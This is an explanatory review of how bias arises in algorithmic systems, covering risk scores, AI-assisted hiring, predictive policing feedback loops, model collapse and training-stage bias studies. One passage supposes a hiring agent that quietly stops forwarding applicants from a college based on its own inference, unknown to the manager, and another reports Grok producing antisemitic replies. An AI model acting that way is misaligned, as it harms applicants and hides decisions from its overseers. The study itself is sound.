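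American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Suresh and Guttag pointed out that some courts have also used such scores to help set the length of sentences. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial needs a forecast for the next few months, but sentencing requires weighing how serious the crime was and how far the defendant was to blame, and the scores don't measure either.

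Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, and neither has a record. Police rearrest young people more often, so an accurate rearrest-risk score will be higher for the 19-year-old. Many judges treat youth as a reason for a shorter sentence, but if they use the score to set the sentence, youth becomes a reason for a longer one.

How a system is used also determines whom its errors hurt. A risk score that counts past arrests might overstate the risk for Black defendants because police have watched their neighbourhoods more closely. That error gets them more help if a probation office uses the score to offer places in a drug treatment programme, but more time in prison if a court uses it to set sentences.

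A score can also become biased because circumstances change, which Friedman and colleagues called emergent bias. Suppose 30 percent of defendants from a poor district miss their hearings, compared with 15 percent of everyone else, mainly because the district has no bus to the courthouse. Developers build a score that reflects this accurately. The county then adds a bus route, and the district's rate of missed hearings falls to 15 percent. Until someone refits the score, it will still rate the district's defendants as twice as risky as others.

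### What judges did with the scores

Developers may also be wrong about how people will use a tool. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, studied the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that it had its largest effect on defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, but more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Nobody oversaw how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

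Kentucky is not unusual. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Uneven use of a score can produce a racial gap in release rates even if the score and every judge treat Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a city and a rural area each have 1,000 defendants, and judges in both places release 60 percent of defendants of each race. Half of the city's defendants are Black, compared with a tenth of the rural area's. The rural judges then start to follow the score and release 70 percent of each race, while the city's judges ignore it. Across both places, the release rate is now 66.4 percent for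 white defendants and 61.7 percent for Black defendants.

Individual judges may also follow the tool for some defendants and not for others. This is called selective adherence when they take only the advice that fits their prejudices. The Intercept cites a 2019 study of how Kentucky's judges used the scores, which found that they were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar one who was white. This is consistent with selective adherence, but the judges may also have known things about the defendants that the researcher could not see in the records.

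Some prominent organisations have withdrawn their support for pretrial risk assessment tools, fearing that they increase detention and racial disparities. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defend the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They rightly point out that if judges mostly disregard a score, neither its critics nor its supporters can attribute the results to it. The tools should be compared with judges who decide unaided, who may also be prejudiced.

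### Biased advice in hiring

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An employer may now draft a job listing with AI, receive applications written with chatbots, and have another AI system sift them for a manager, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The manager is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to a survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025).

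Wilson and her co-workers tested whether people catch a racial bias. They recruited Americans online and analysed the choices of 528. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, because earlier research had found that AI screening produced larger gaps by race than by gender.

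The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates for quality, so a participant who was paying attention had to pick either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others. Participants made their first choice without advice. In three further rounds they saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made the recommendations neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. They based the moderate level on how often three real language models favored white candidates, and reversed those rates to create a bias in the other direction.

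The table gives the percentage of recommendations that favoured white candidates and the estimated percentage of rounds in which participants picked a white majority. The high-status jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and the low-status ones included housekeeper and usher.

| Recommendations | System, high-status | People, high-status | System, low-status | People, low-status |
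|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias, for white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate bias, against white candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One-sided, for white candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| One-sided, against white candidates | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, whichever race it favoured, and resisted only slightly when the recommendations were completely one-sided. Neither their scores on an Implicit Association Test about race and status nor their stated beliefs helped predict their choices.

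The recommendations also influenced participants who rated them as unimportant. One-sided advice that matched racial stereotypes changed these participants' choices by only 4 percent on average, but one-sided advice that ran against the stereotypes changed them by 49.3 percent. People may recognise and discount a familiar prejudice but fail to notice an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs further testing.

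When people took the Implicit Association Test before choosing a candidate instead of afterwards, they chose candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype about 13 percent more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between particular conditions was. Employers already use such tests in training, so the idea would be easy to try, but the evidence for it is weak.

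The effect was probably larger than it would be in an ordinary office because the candidates were matched. Participants had little reason to prefer one qualified man to another, so they lost nothing by following the advice. A recruiter who sees an obviously better candidate might overrule the system. Most participants were not experienced recruiters. The researchers also had to discard part of the data because of an error in some of the early recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds. However, real shortlists often contain people of similar merit, and the researchers chose the four-minute limit to match the time pressure of real screening.

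The participants behaved very differently from Kentucky's judges. The judges had long-standing habits and knew things about each defendant that were not in the score, while the participants had a minute per qualified résumé and no stake in the result. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard, even where the law requires it, unless the reviewer has independent information and enough time to use it.

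### Learning a system's bias

People who work with a biased system may also become more biased in their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In most of the experiments, they used "bias" in its statistical sense of a systematic error, which they could measure against a correct answer.

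In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.08 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65.33 percent of new arrays.

This classifier had gained accuracy by favouring the more common answer in unclear cases, like the one that labels everyone in a dark kitchen photograph as a woman. Glickman and Sharot checked this by changing the labels. The classifier showed a 3-point bias towards "sad" when trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, but classified every array as sad when trained on random labels with the same bias.

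New participants then judged arrays of faces, saw the classifier's answer after each one, and could change their own. Before using the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. During the interaction, their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time on average and 61.44 percent in the last block of trials. Their own perception of the faces had shifted toward the classifier's answers, so they were no longer just deferring to it.

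Other groups received answers from people instead of the classifier, or were told falsely where the answers came from. The last column of the table gives the rise in "more sad" answers from each group's own baseline.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement (%) | Rise in "more sad" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| People | AI | 31.8 | 2.5 |
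| AI | A person | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| People | A person | 11.3 | 0.9 |

The label "AI" roughly doubled or tripled people's willingness to change an answer. But even participants who didn't know they were dealing with a machine absorbed more bias from the classifier than from people. The classifier was more biased and more consistent than people, which made its pattern easier to learn. The 0.9-point rise in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance.

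In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After working with it, participants' own estimates were 2.66 points too high, compared with 0.62 before, an increase of about a twelfth of the algorithm's error. When another 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks of trials, the shift reached about 5 points and was still growing. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.03 to 13.48 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

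In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.36 percent of the time before they saw the generated pictures and 38.20 percent afterwards. The pictures appeared three at a time for a second and a half, about as long as people look at an image on a phone. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed, from 28.42 to 27.28 percent.

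A rise of six points after such brief exposure is notable, but the researchers measured it immediately, and it may fade. Some participants may also have taken the pictures as information about who does the job. That would be reasonable if they trusted the pictures, but the information from Stable Diffusion was wrong, since women hold more than half of these jobs in the United States.

### Tay and Grok

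Users can also change a system directly. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. As Lum and Isaac (2016) recount in *To predict and serve?*, users of the message board 4chan organised to flood it with misogynistic and otherwise offensive tweets, which became part of the data it learned from. Within a day it was producing similar tweets, and Microsoft suspended the account. The bias came from data added after release, because Microsoft had let anyone on Twitter contribute to the training data and prejudiced people had the strongest motive to do so.

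Companies now rarely let a public chatbot learn directly from its conversations, but they can change its behaviour within minutes by editing its standing instructions. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo extremist posts.

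The explanation accounts for the timing of Grok's antisemitic replies but not their content. An instruction to be blunt and match the user's tone contains no antisemitism, so that must have come from the posts Grok was answering, its training, or both. The same instructions might have done much less damage on a website with different users. Testing the model alone would have missed the problem, because it came from the combination of model, instructions and audience.

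An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks could change after release without anyone retraining it or editing its instructions. Suppose a manager turns down three graduates of a women's college for reasons unrelated to the college. A hiring agent might record that the manager does not want applicants from that college and stop forwarding them, and the manager might never find out.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

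A feedback loop begins when a system's decisions affect which data it receives. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the police send a patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol logs 10 offences there. After ten days the records list 160 offences in the first district and 40 in the second, and the first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 percent. All the new entries may be genuine, but no patrol was in the second district to record the crime there.

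Lum and Isaac tested this with the algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It predicts the rate of crime in an area *r* at time *t* as

*λᵣ*(*t*) = *μᵣ* + Σ *θω* e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μᵣ* is the area's usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier recorded incidents, each at a time *tᵢ*. Each incident immediately raises the prediction by *θω*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula has no term for race or for where the police were looking for crime.

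To find out how far police records differ from actual crime, the researchers compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. Black residents would have had extra patrols sent to their areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

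The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by reproducing the bias in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and included the added crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere then widened steadily.

### Why the loop runs away, and how to correct it

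*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out when this happens. In its model, a single officer chooses between districts A and B at random, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded in each. The records are represented by an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

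If both districts have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With starting numbers of 60 and 40, this value averages 60 percent and usually lies between 50 and 70 percent. However long the process runs, the share does not tend to move towards the correct 50 percent, because the officer finds more crime in A simply by going there more often.

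If the two districts' crime rates differ at all, the officer ends up going only to the district with more crime. If the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B, B eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B about 52 percent of them.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. In the basic urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11, so the records would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold before B had ten times as many as A. The loop runs faster when the gap in crime rates is wider or when the system gives old records less weight, as PredPol's does. A simulation that also gave old records less weight used estimated drug use for the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. One neighbourhood should have received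 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving practically all of them.

Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and both follow the true crime rate, the formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60 percent of patrols, which is only about 3 points too many. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

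Their correction is to discard some of what patrols discover. If a district receives 90 percent of the patrols, the police should drop 90 percent of the incidents discovered there before feeding the data to the system, and in the other district they should drop 10 percent. Let *p* be the share of patrols that go to A, and let *λ*_A and *λ*_B be the crime rates. The expected numbers of new records are then

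A: *p* · *λ*_A · (1 − *p*)  B: (1 − *p*) · *λ*_B · *p*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both, so new records accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates, regardless of where patrols have been. A police department could make this change without access to the software's internal workings. Incidents that residents report stay in the data, since patrols did not produce them. With this change, PredPol's predictions in 300 simulated year-long runs were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates.

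The correction fails if one district gets no patrols. In the example of 160 and 40 records, *p* is 1 for the first district, so the police would have to discard every record and would learn nothing. They can discover the system's error only if some patrols go to the second district.

The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people twice as readily in one district, they will discover twice as many drug offences there on each visit, and the corrected data will preserve that ratio. The correction can remove bias that comes from where officers go, but not from what they do there. Ensign and colleagues say their solution might not work once discoveries and reports no longer track the true rate.

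### Objections to the simulations

The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac's study used no actual predictions from a police department. The researchers had instead run the published algorithm on drug crimes. PredPol dismissed criticism like theirs because its software doesn't use data on race. The loop also depended on an assumed 20 percent rise in recorded crime, which made some growth in the predictions inevitable. The simulation therefore can't establish how strong the loop is in a real city.

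Critics also questioned the estimates of drug use, which were based on where people live, not where they buy or use drugs. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, points out that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates, because extra crimes discovered in the targeted areas would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative. This answers the criticism of the estimates but does not show how large the effect is.

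*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the main evidence from real patrols. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. Officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked them.

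The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the areas to patrol and days when analysts chose them. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

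This is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in the short run. But the analysts may have been biased themselves, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The design is also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm's days and the analysts' days alternated within the same divisions, so records made under one could influence later maps made by the other.

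The trial also used different data from the simulation. Its algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, whereas police find most drug offences by looking for them. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system forecasts from arrests or from crimes that depend on officers' discretion, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The risk of bias is greatest when a system learns mainly from crimes that police discover.

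The Markup later examined PredPol's real forecasts and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This doesn't establish a feedback loop, because biased records or differences in reported crime could produce the same pattern without one.

Other systems, such as hiring models, also have one-sided data. An employer learns how well its recruits perform, but never how well the applicants it rejected would have done. If a hiring model wrongly rates women as unsuitable, it will receive few examples that could prove it wrong. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same cycle in hiring tools trained on past decisions. As in policing, part of the remedy is to explore deliberately, for example by interviewing a few applicants whom the model ranked low.

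### Generated text in later corpora

Language models also create a feedback loop, because people publish what the models write and developers collect it to train later models. Communications of the ACM reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in everyday conversation. If so, the models may influence even the text that people write unaided. That example is weak, since people said "sounds good" long before chatbots, but the feedback loop through published text doesn't depend on it.

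Dialects can become rarer in training data because assistants tend to answer in mainstream English. Suppose African American English (AAE) makes up 1 percent of what people write, models generate half of each new training corpus, and a model produces AAE half as often as it occurs in its training text. The next corpus will contain 0.75 percent AAE (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). If this process repeats, the share will level off at about 0.67 percent because people keep contributing new text. If corpora contained only generated text, the share would halve each time and reach about 0.03 percent after five rounds.

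Rare features can disappear by chance even when a model is built to generate them at the same rate as they occur in its training data. A grammatical construction that occurs in one sentence in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 generated sentences. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample would have no examples of it, and neither would later models trained only on that model's output.

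Researchers have found this kind of loss in experiments. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models lost rare content first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every round greatly reduced the damage. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, also from 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot found that minority groups could lose representation over successive models even when the first dataset was unbiased. Their experiments used images, so they support the general mechanism but don't measure how fast a dialect would disappear from text.

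The loop can also distort a dialect without making it rarer. Deas and colleagues' annotators suspected that many of the texts with AAE features in C4 were machine-generated, even though that corpus is more than three years older than ChatGPT. A developer who collects newer web pages to get more AAE may therefore collect more imitations of it, and a classifier that identifies the dialect by its vocabulary will count them as genuine.

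## Which stage contributes most, and can a later stage undo an earlier one?

Language models seem to acquire most of their associations with social groups in pretraining, and many remain after ordinary post-training. But these associations do not reliably predict how a finished system behaves. In some tasks the later training data matter more, and post-training can greatly change a model's answers.

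### Four ways to locate a bias

The simplest method is to test successive checkpoints. If a bias score is 50 percent at one checkpoint and 58 percent at the next, something in the training between them raised it. This shows when the bias increased, but it can't separate the effects of the text from those of the training settings, because the two act together.

Retraining a model with one thing changed is closer to a controlled experiment. If two models are trained identically except that one's corpus leaves out Reddit, any difference in bias beyond chance must come from Reddit. To learn how large chance differences are, researchers also train models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Pretraining a model many times is expensive, so these experiments mostly use small models.

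Post-training takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, so researchers can swap the post-training data between two pretrained models. Suppose base model A has a bias score of 60 after training on one set of example answers and 58 after another, while base model B scores 42 and 40. Changing the base moves the score by 18 points and changing the examples moves it by 2, so most of the difference comes from the base. The 18 points reflect every difference between the two base models, including their size and design as well as their corpora.

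Activation patching looks inside a model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers first measure how much more probable the model finds "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" than the same sentence with "diligent". They then add random noise to the representation of "Italy", which weakens the preference. In a third run they keep the noise but copy some of the original activations back in. If the preference returns, those activations helped to cause it. The share of the preference that returns is

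(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the average preference for stereotyped sentences in that run, measured in log probability. If the preference is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after copying, the share is 0.75. Researchers can also copy activations from a pretrained model into its post-trained version, to test whether the two represent the bias in the same way.

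### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues, who linked models' preferences to word counts in their corpora, used all of these methods except swapping. They tested over 780 checkpoints, including models trained with 10 random seeds and 25 data recipes. Their main tests were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which pair each stereotyped sentence with one that is not stereotyped. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability.

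In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the sharpest rise came within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8 percent of pretraining. On CrowS-Pairs, nearly two-thirds of the rise had happened by step 10,000, about 0.5 percent of the way through. The table gives the scores at five points. Mid-training is a shorter phase between pretraining and post-training.

| Type of bias (number of pairs) | Untrained | 7% through pretraining | End of pretraining | End of mid-training | After post-training |
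|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,677) | 46.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Race or colour (508) | 52.6 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Gender (320) | 56.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Religion (111) | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 28.0 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

The overall score hardly changed after the early rise, but post-training lowered the scores for race and sexual orientation and raised the one for gender.

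The untrained model had learned nothing about religion, yet it favoured the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7 percent of the religion pairs, likely because of the tokeniser. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, and the test divides a sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, so the sentence with fewer tokens per byte scores higher. A score of 50 percent is therefore an unreliable sign of neutrality, and part of the early rise may come from this effect fading as the model learns which words are common.

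The link with word counts, which was adjusted for sentence length, is better evidence that the model was learning stereotypes. It was consistently significant from step 2,000 onward on both tests. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B also acquired their biases early.

Yahia and colleagues argue that a model picks up stereotypes as part of learning to predict language. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. But the result is consistent with the co-occurrence account.

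### Random seeds and data recipes

The experiment with seeds used ten versions of Pythia 410M. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points. Yahia and colleagues think this shows that overall scores can hide large differences in particular biases.

The small number of test pairs may explain most of the large spread on physical appearance. Only 72 pairs concern appearance, so 19.4 points is 14 pairs. If a change of seed flips pairs roughly independently, the spread should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Scaling the 3.9-point spread for 1,677 pairs down to 72 pairs gives 3.9 × √(1,677/72), or about 19 points, so the appearance pairs need not be unusually sensitive to the seed. A developer can't reduce bias by choosing a seed that scores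 well, because the seeds that came closest to 50 percent on one test did not do so on the other.

The 25 recipes had mixed effects. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, lowered the overall score but raised the physical appearance score. Mixing two corpora produced no clear trend. As the share of the heavily filtered DCLM-Baseline rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25, the StereoSet score was 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9.

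Each recipe's score came from a single seed, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The seed experiment gives only a rough idea of how much scores vary between seeds, because it used a smaller model from another family.

The results from Yahia and colleagues support the claim that these biases start in pretraining, but not their stronger conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention at that stage. None of the recipes reliably reduced bias across types and tests, so the experiment didn't identify an intervention that works. They also didn't try any post-training of their own aimed at the stereotypes in the tests.

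### What post-training leaves in place

The patching experiments compared pretrained and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Activations copied from one version into the other restored about as much of the stereotyped preference as a model's own activations did. Post-training apparently kept the internal representation of the bias. It changed the strength of the preference modestly and in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race weakened slightly in all three. These results fit the earlier findings that covert dialect bias survived human feedback and that reward models kept values from their base models.

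Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report the main swapping experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, mostly errors of reasoning rather than prejudices. One example is the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds per combination.

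The researchers treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and tested whether models with the same base were closer together than models with the same instruction data. The average distance between groups was about 12 percent larger than the distance within them when they grouped the models by base, and about 4 percent larger when they grouped them by instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained.

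Pretraining therefore mattered more, but post-training still had a clear effect. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original post-training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the post-training data, most T5-based models still scored above zero and most OLMo-based ones below it, so the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that post-training brought out.

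Prejudices may behave differently from errors of reasoning. The main experiment also used a form of training that takes less computation because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, though the Llama and Mistral versions had gone through full training.

### When later data matter more

The answer changes when developers fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they train it further for a single task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a pretrained model's biases carry over into the finished classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

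Reducing bias in the pretrained model made little difference to bias in the finished classifier. However strongly the researchers applied a debiasing method to the model's embeddings, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". They had removed the pronouns, so the classifier was relying on other clues. Even a model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

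The fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's gender gap than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5 percent higher. A reduction in the pretrained model's pronoun bias as large as the one debiasing had achieved for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5 percent in that relative rate.

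Correcting the fine-tuning data failed too. Balancing the pronouns in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. For the toxicity classifier, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The pretrained model's biases about those terms still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, compared with 0.09 for a model without pretraining. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had learned from the web that people use the word as an insult.

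Either stage alone was enough to introduce these toxicity biases, so cleaning only one had little effect. Skipping pretraining is impractical because it cut the toxicity classifier's accuracy from 94.3 to 67.4 percent.

Some early repairs do survive later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained a language model to perform a task with less bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without further precautions. The second classifier could still benefit from the first repair. Training a model to behave differently on a real task may change more of it than editing its embeddings does, since early embedding repairs left most of the gender information in place.

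In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave versions of RoBERTa extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then fine-tuned every version on the same data to detect hate speech. Before the extra pretraining, they removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful. The table shows how well each version detected hate speech against four groups; higher scores are better.

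| Target | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate against white people, but the results for men were mixed. Overall performance hardly differed between versions. The earlier text affected the finished classifier, but most differences were about two points or less. This is compatible with Steed and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning data had the larger effect.

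The extra pretraining also shows how far later text can shift a model's earlier political leaning. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a questionnaire scale from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most other shifts were much smaller, and Feng and colleagues could not push the model to either extreme by training it for longer on more partisan text.

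Post-training can have larger effects on what chat models write. Sun and colleagues found that it made Llama 3 70B far less likely to agree with biased statements but more likely to pair words in a biased way. Gadhia and colleagues found that it sharply shifted the gender balance of OLMo 3's stories. Yahia and colleagues' sentence tests showed no change that large after early pretraining.

### Why the results clash

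These studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Post-training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, and a sentence-probability test contains no request. A model can learn to reject a stereotype when a user asks about it and still assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A decision, such as whom to interview, differs from both because it also depends on the other information in the prompt.

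In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether biased associations in word embeddings predict bias in the programs built on them. They made embeddings more or less biased, measured the associations with the Word Embedding Association Test, and built programs on the embeddings. One program worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between the association score and the program's bias held in all conditions.

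For pronouns, there was a moderate correlation with one type of embedding and none with the other. A link was most likely here because the test and the task both used common words about careers. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. The two types of embedding began with opposite biases, although both came from tweets. With one type, the program's precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate against men than for hate against women, while with the other it was 4 points lower.

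Later work suggests that the choice of words explains some of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using association words taken from the task tests. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a strong correlation from earlier research, measured the associations on a different dataset, and found that the correlation disappeared. An association score may therefore predict a system's behaviour only when the two tests closely match, which limits its use as a general safety check.

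The gap also appears in current models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models by asking them to divide 100 points between high-status and lower-status schooling for people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave high-status schooling significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid who were identical except for their surnames. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was smaller than the minimum that Abdullah X had set in advance for an effect to matter. The other three results were imprecise or borderline.

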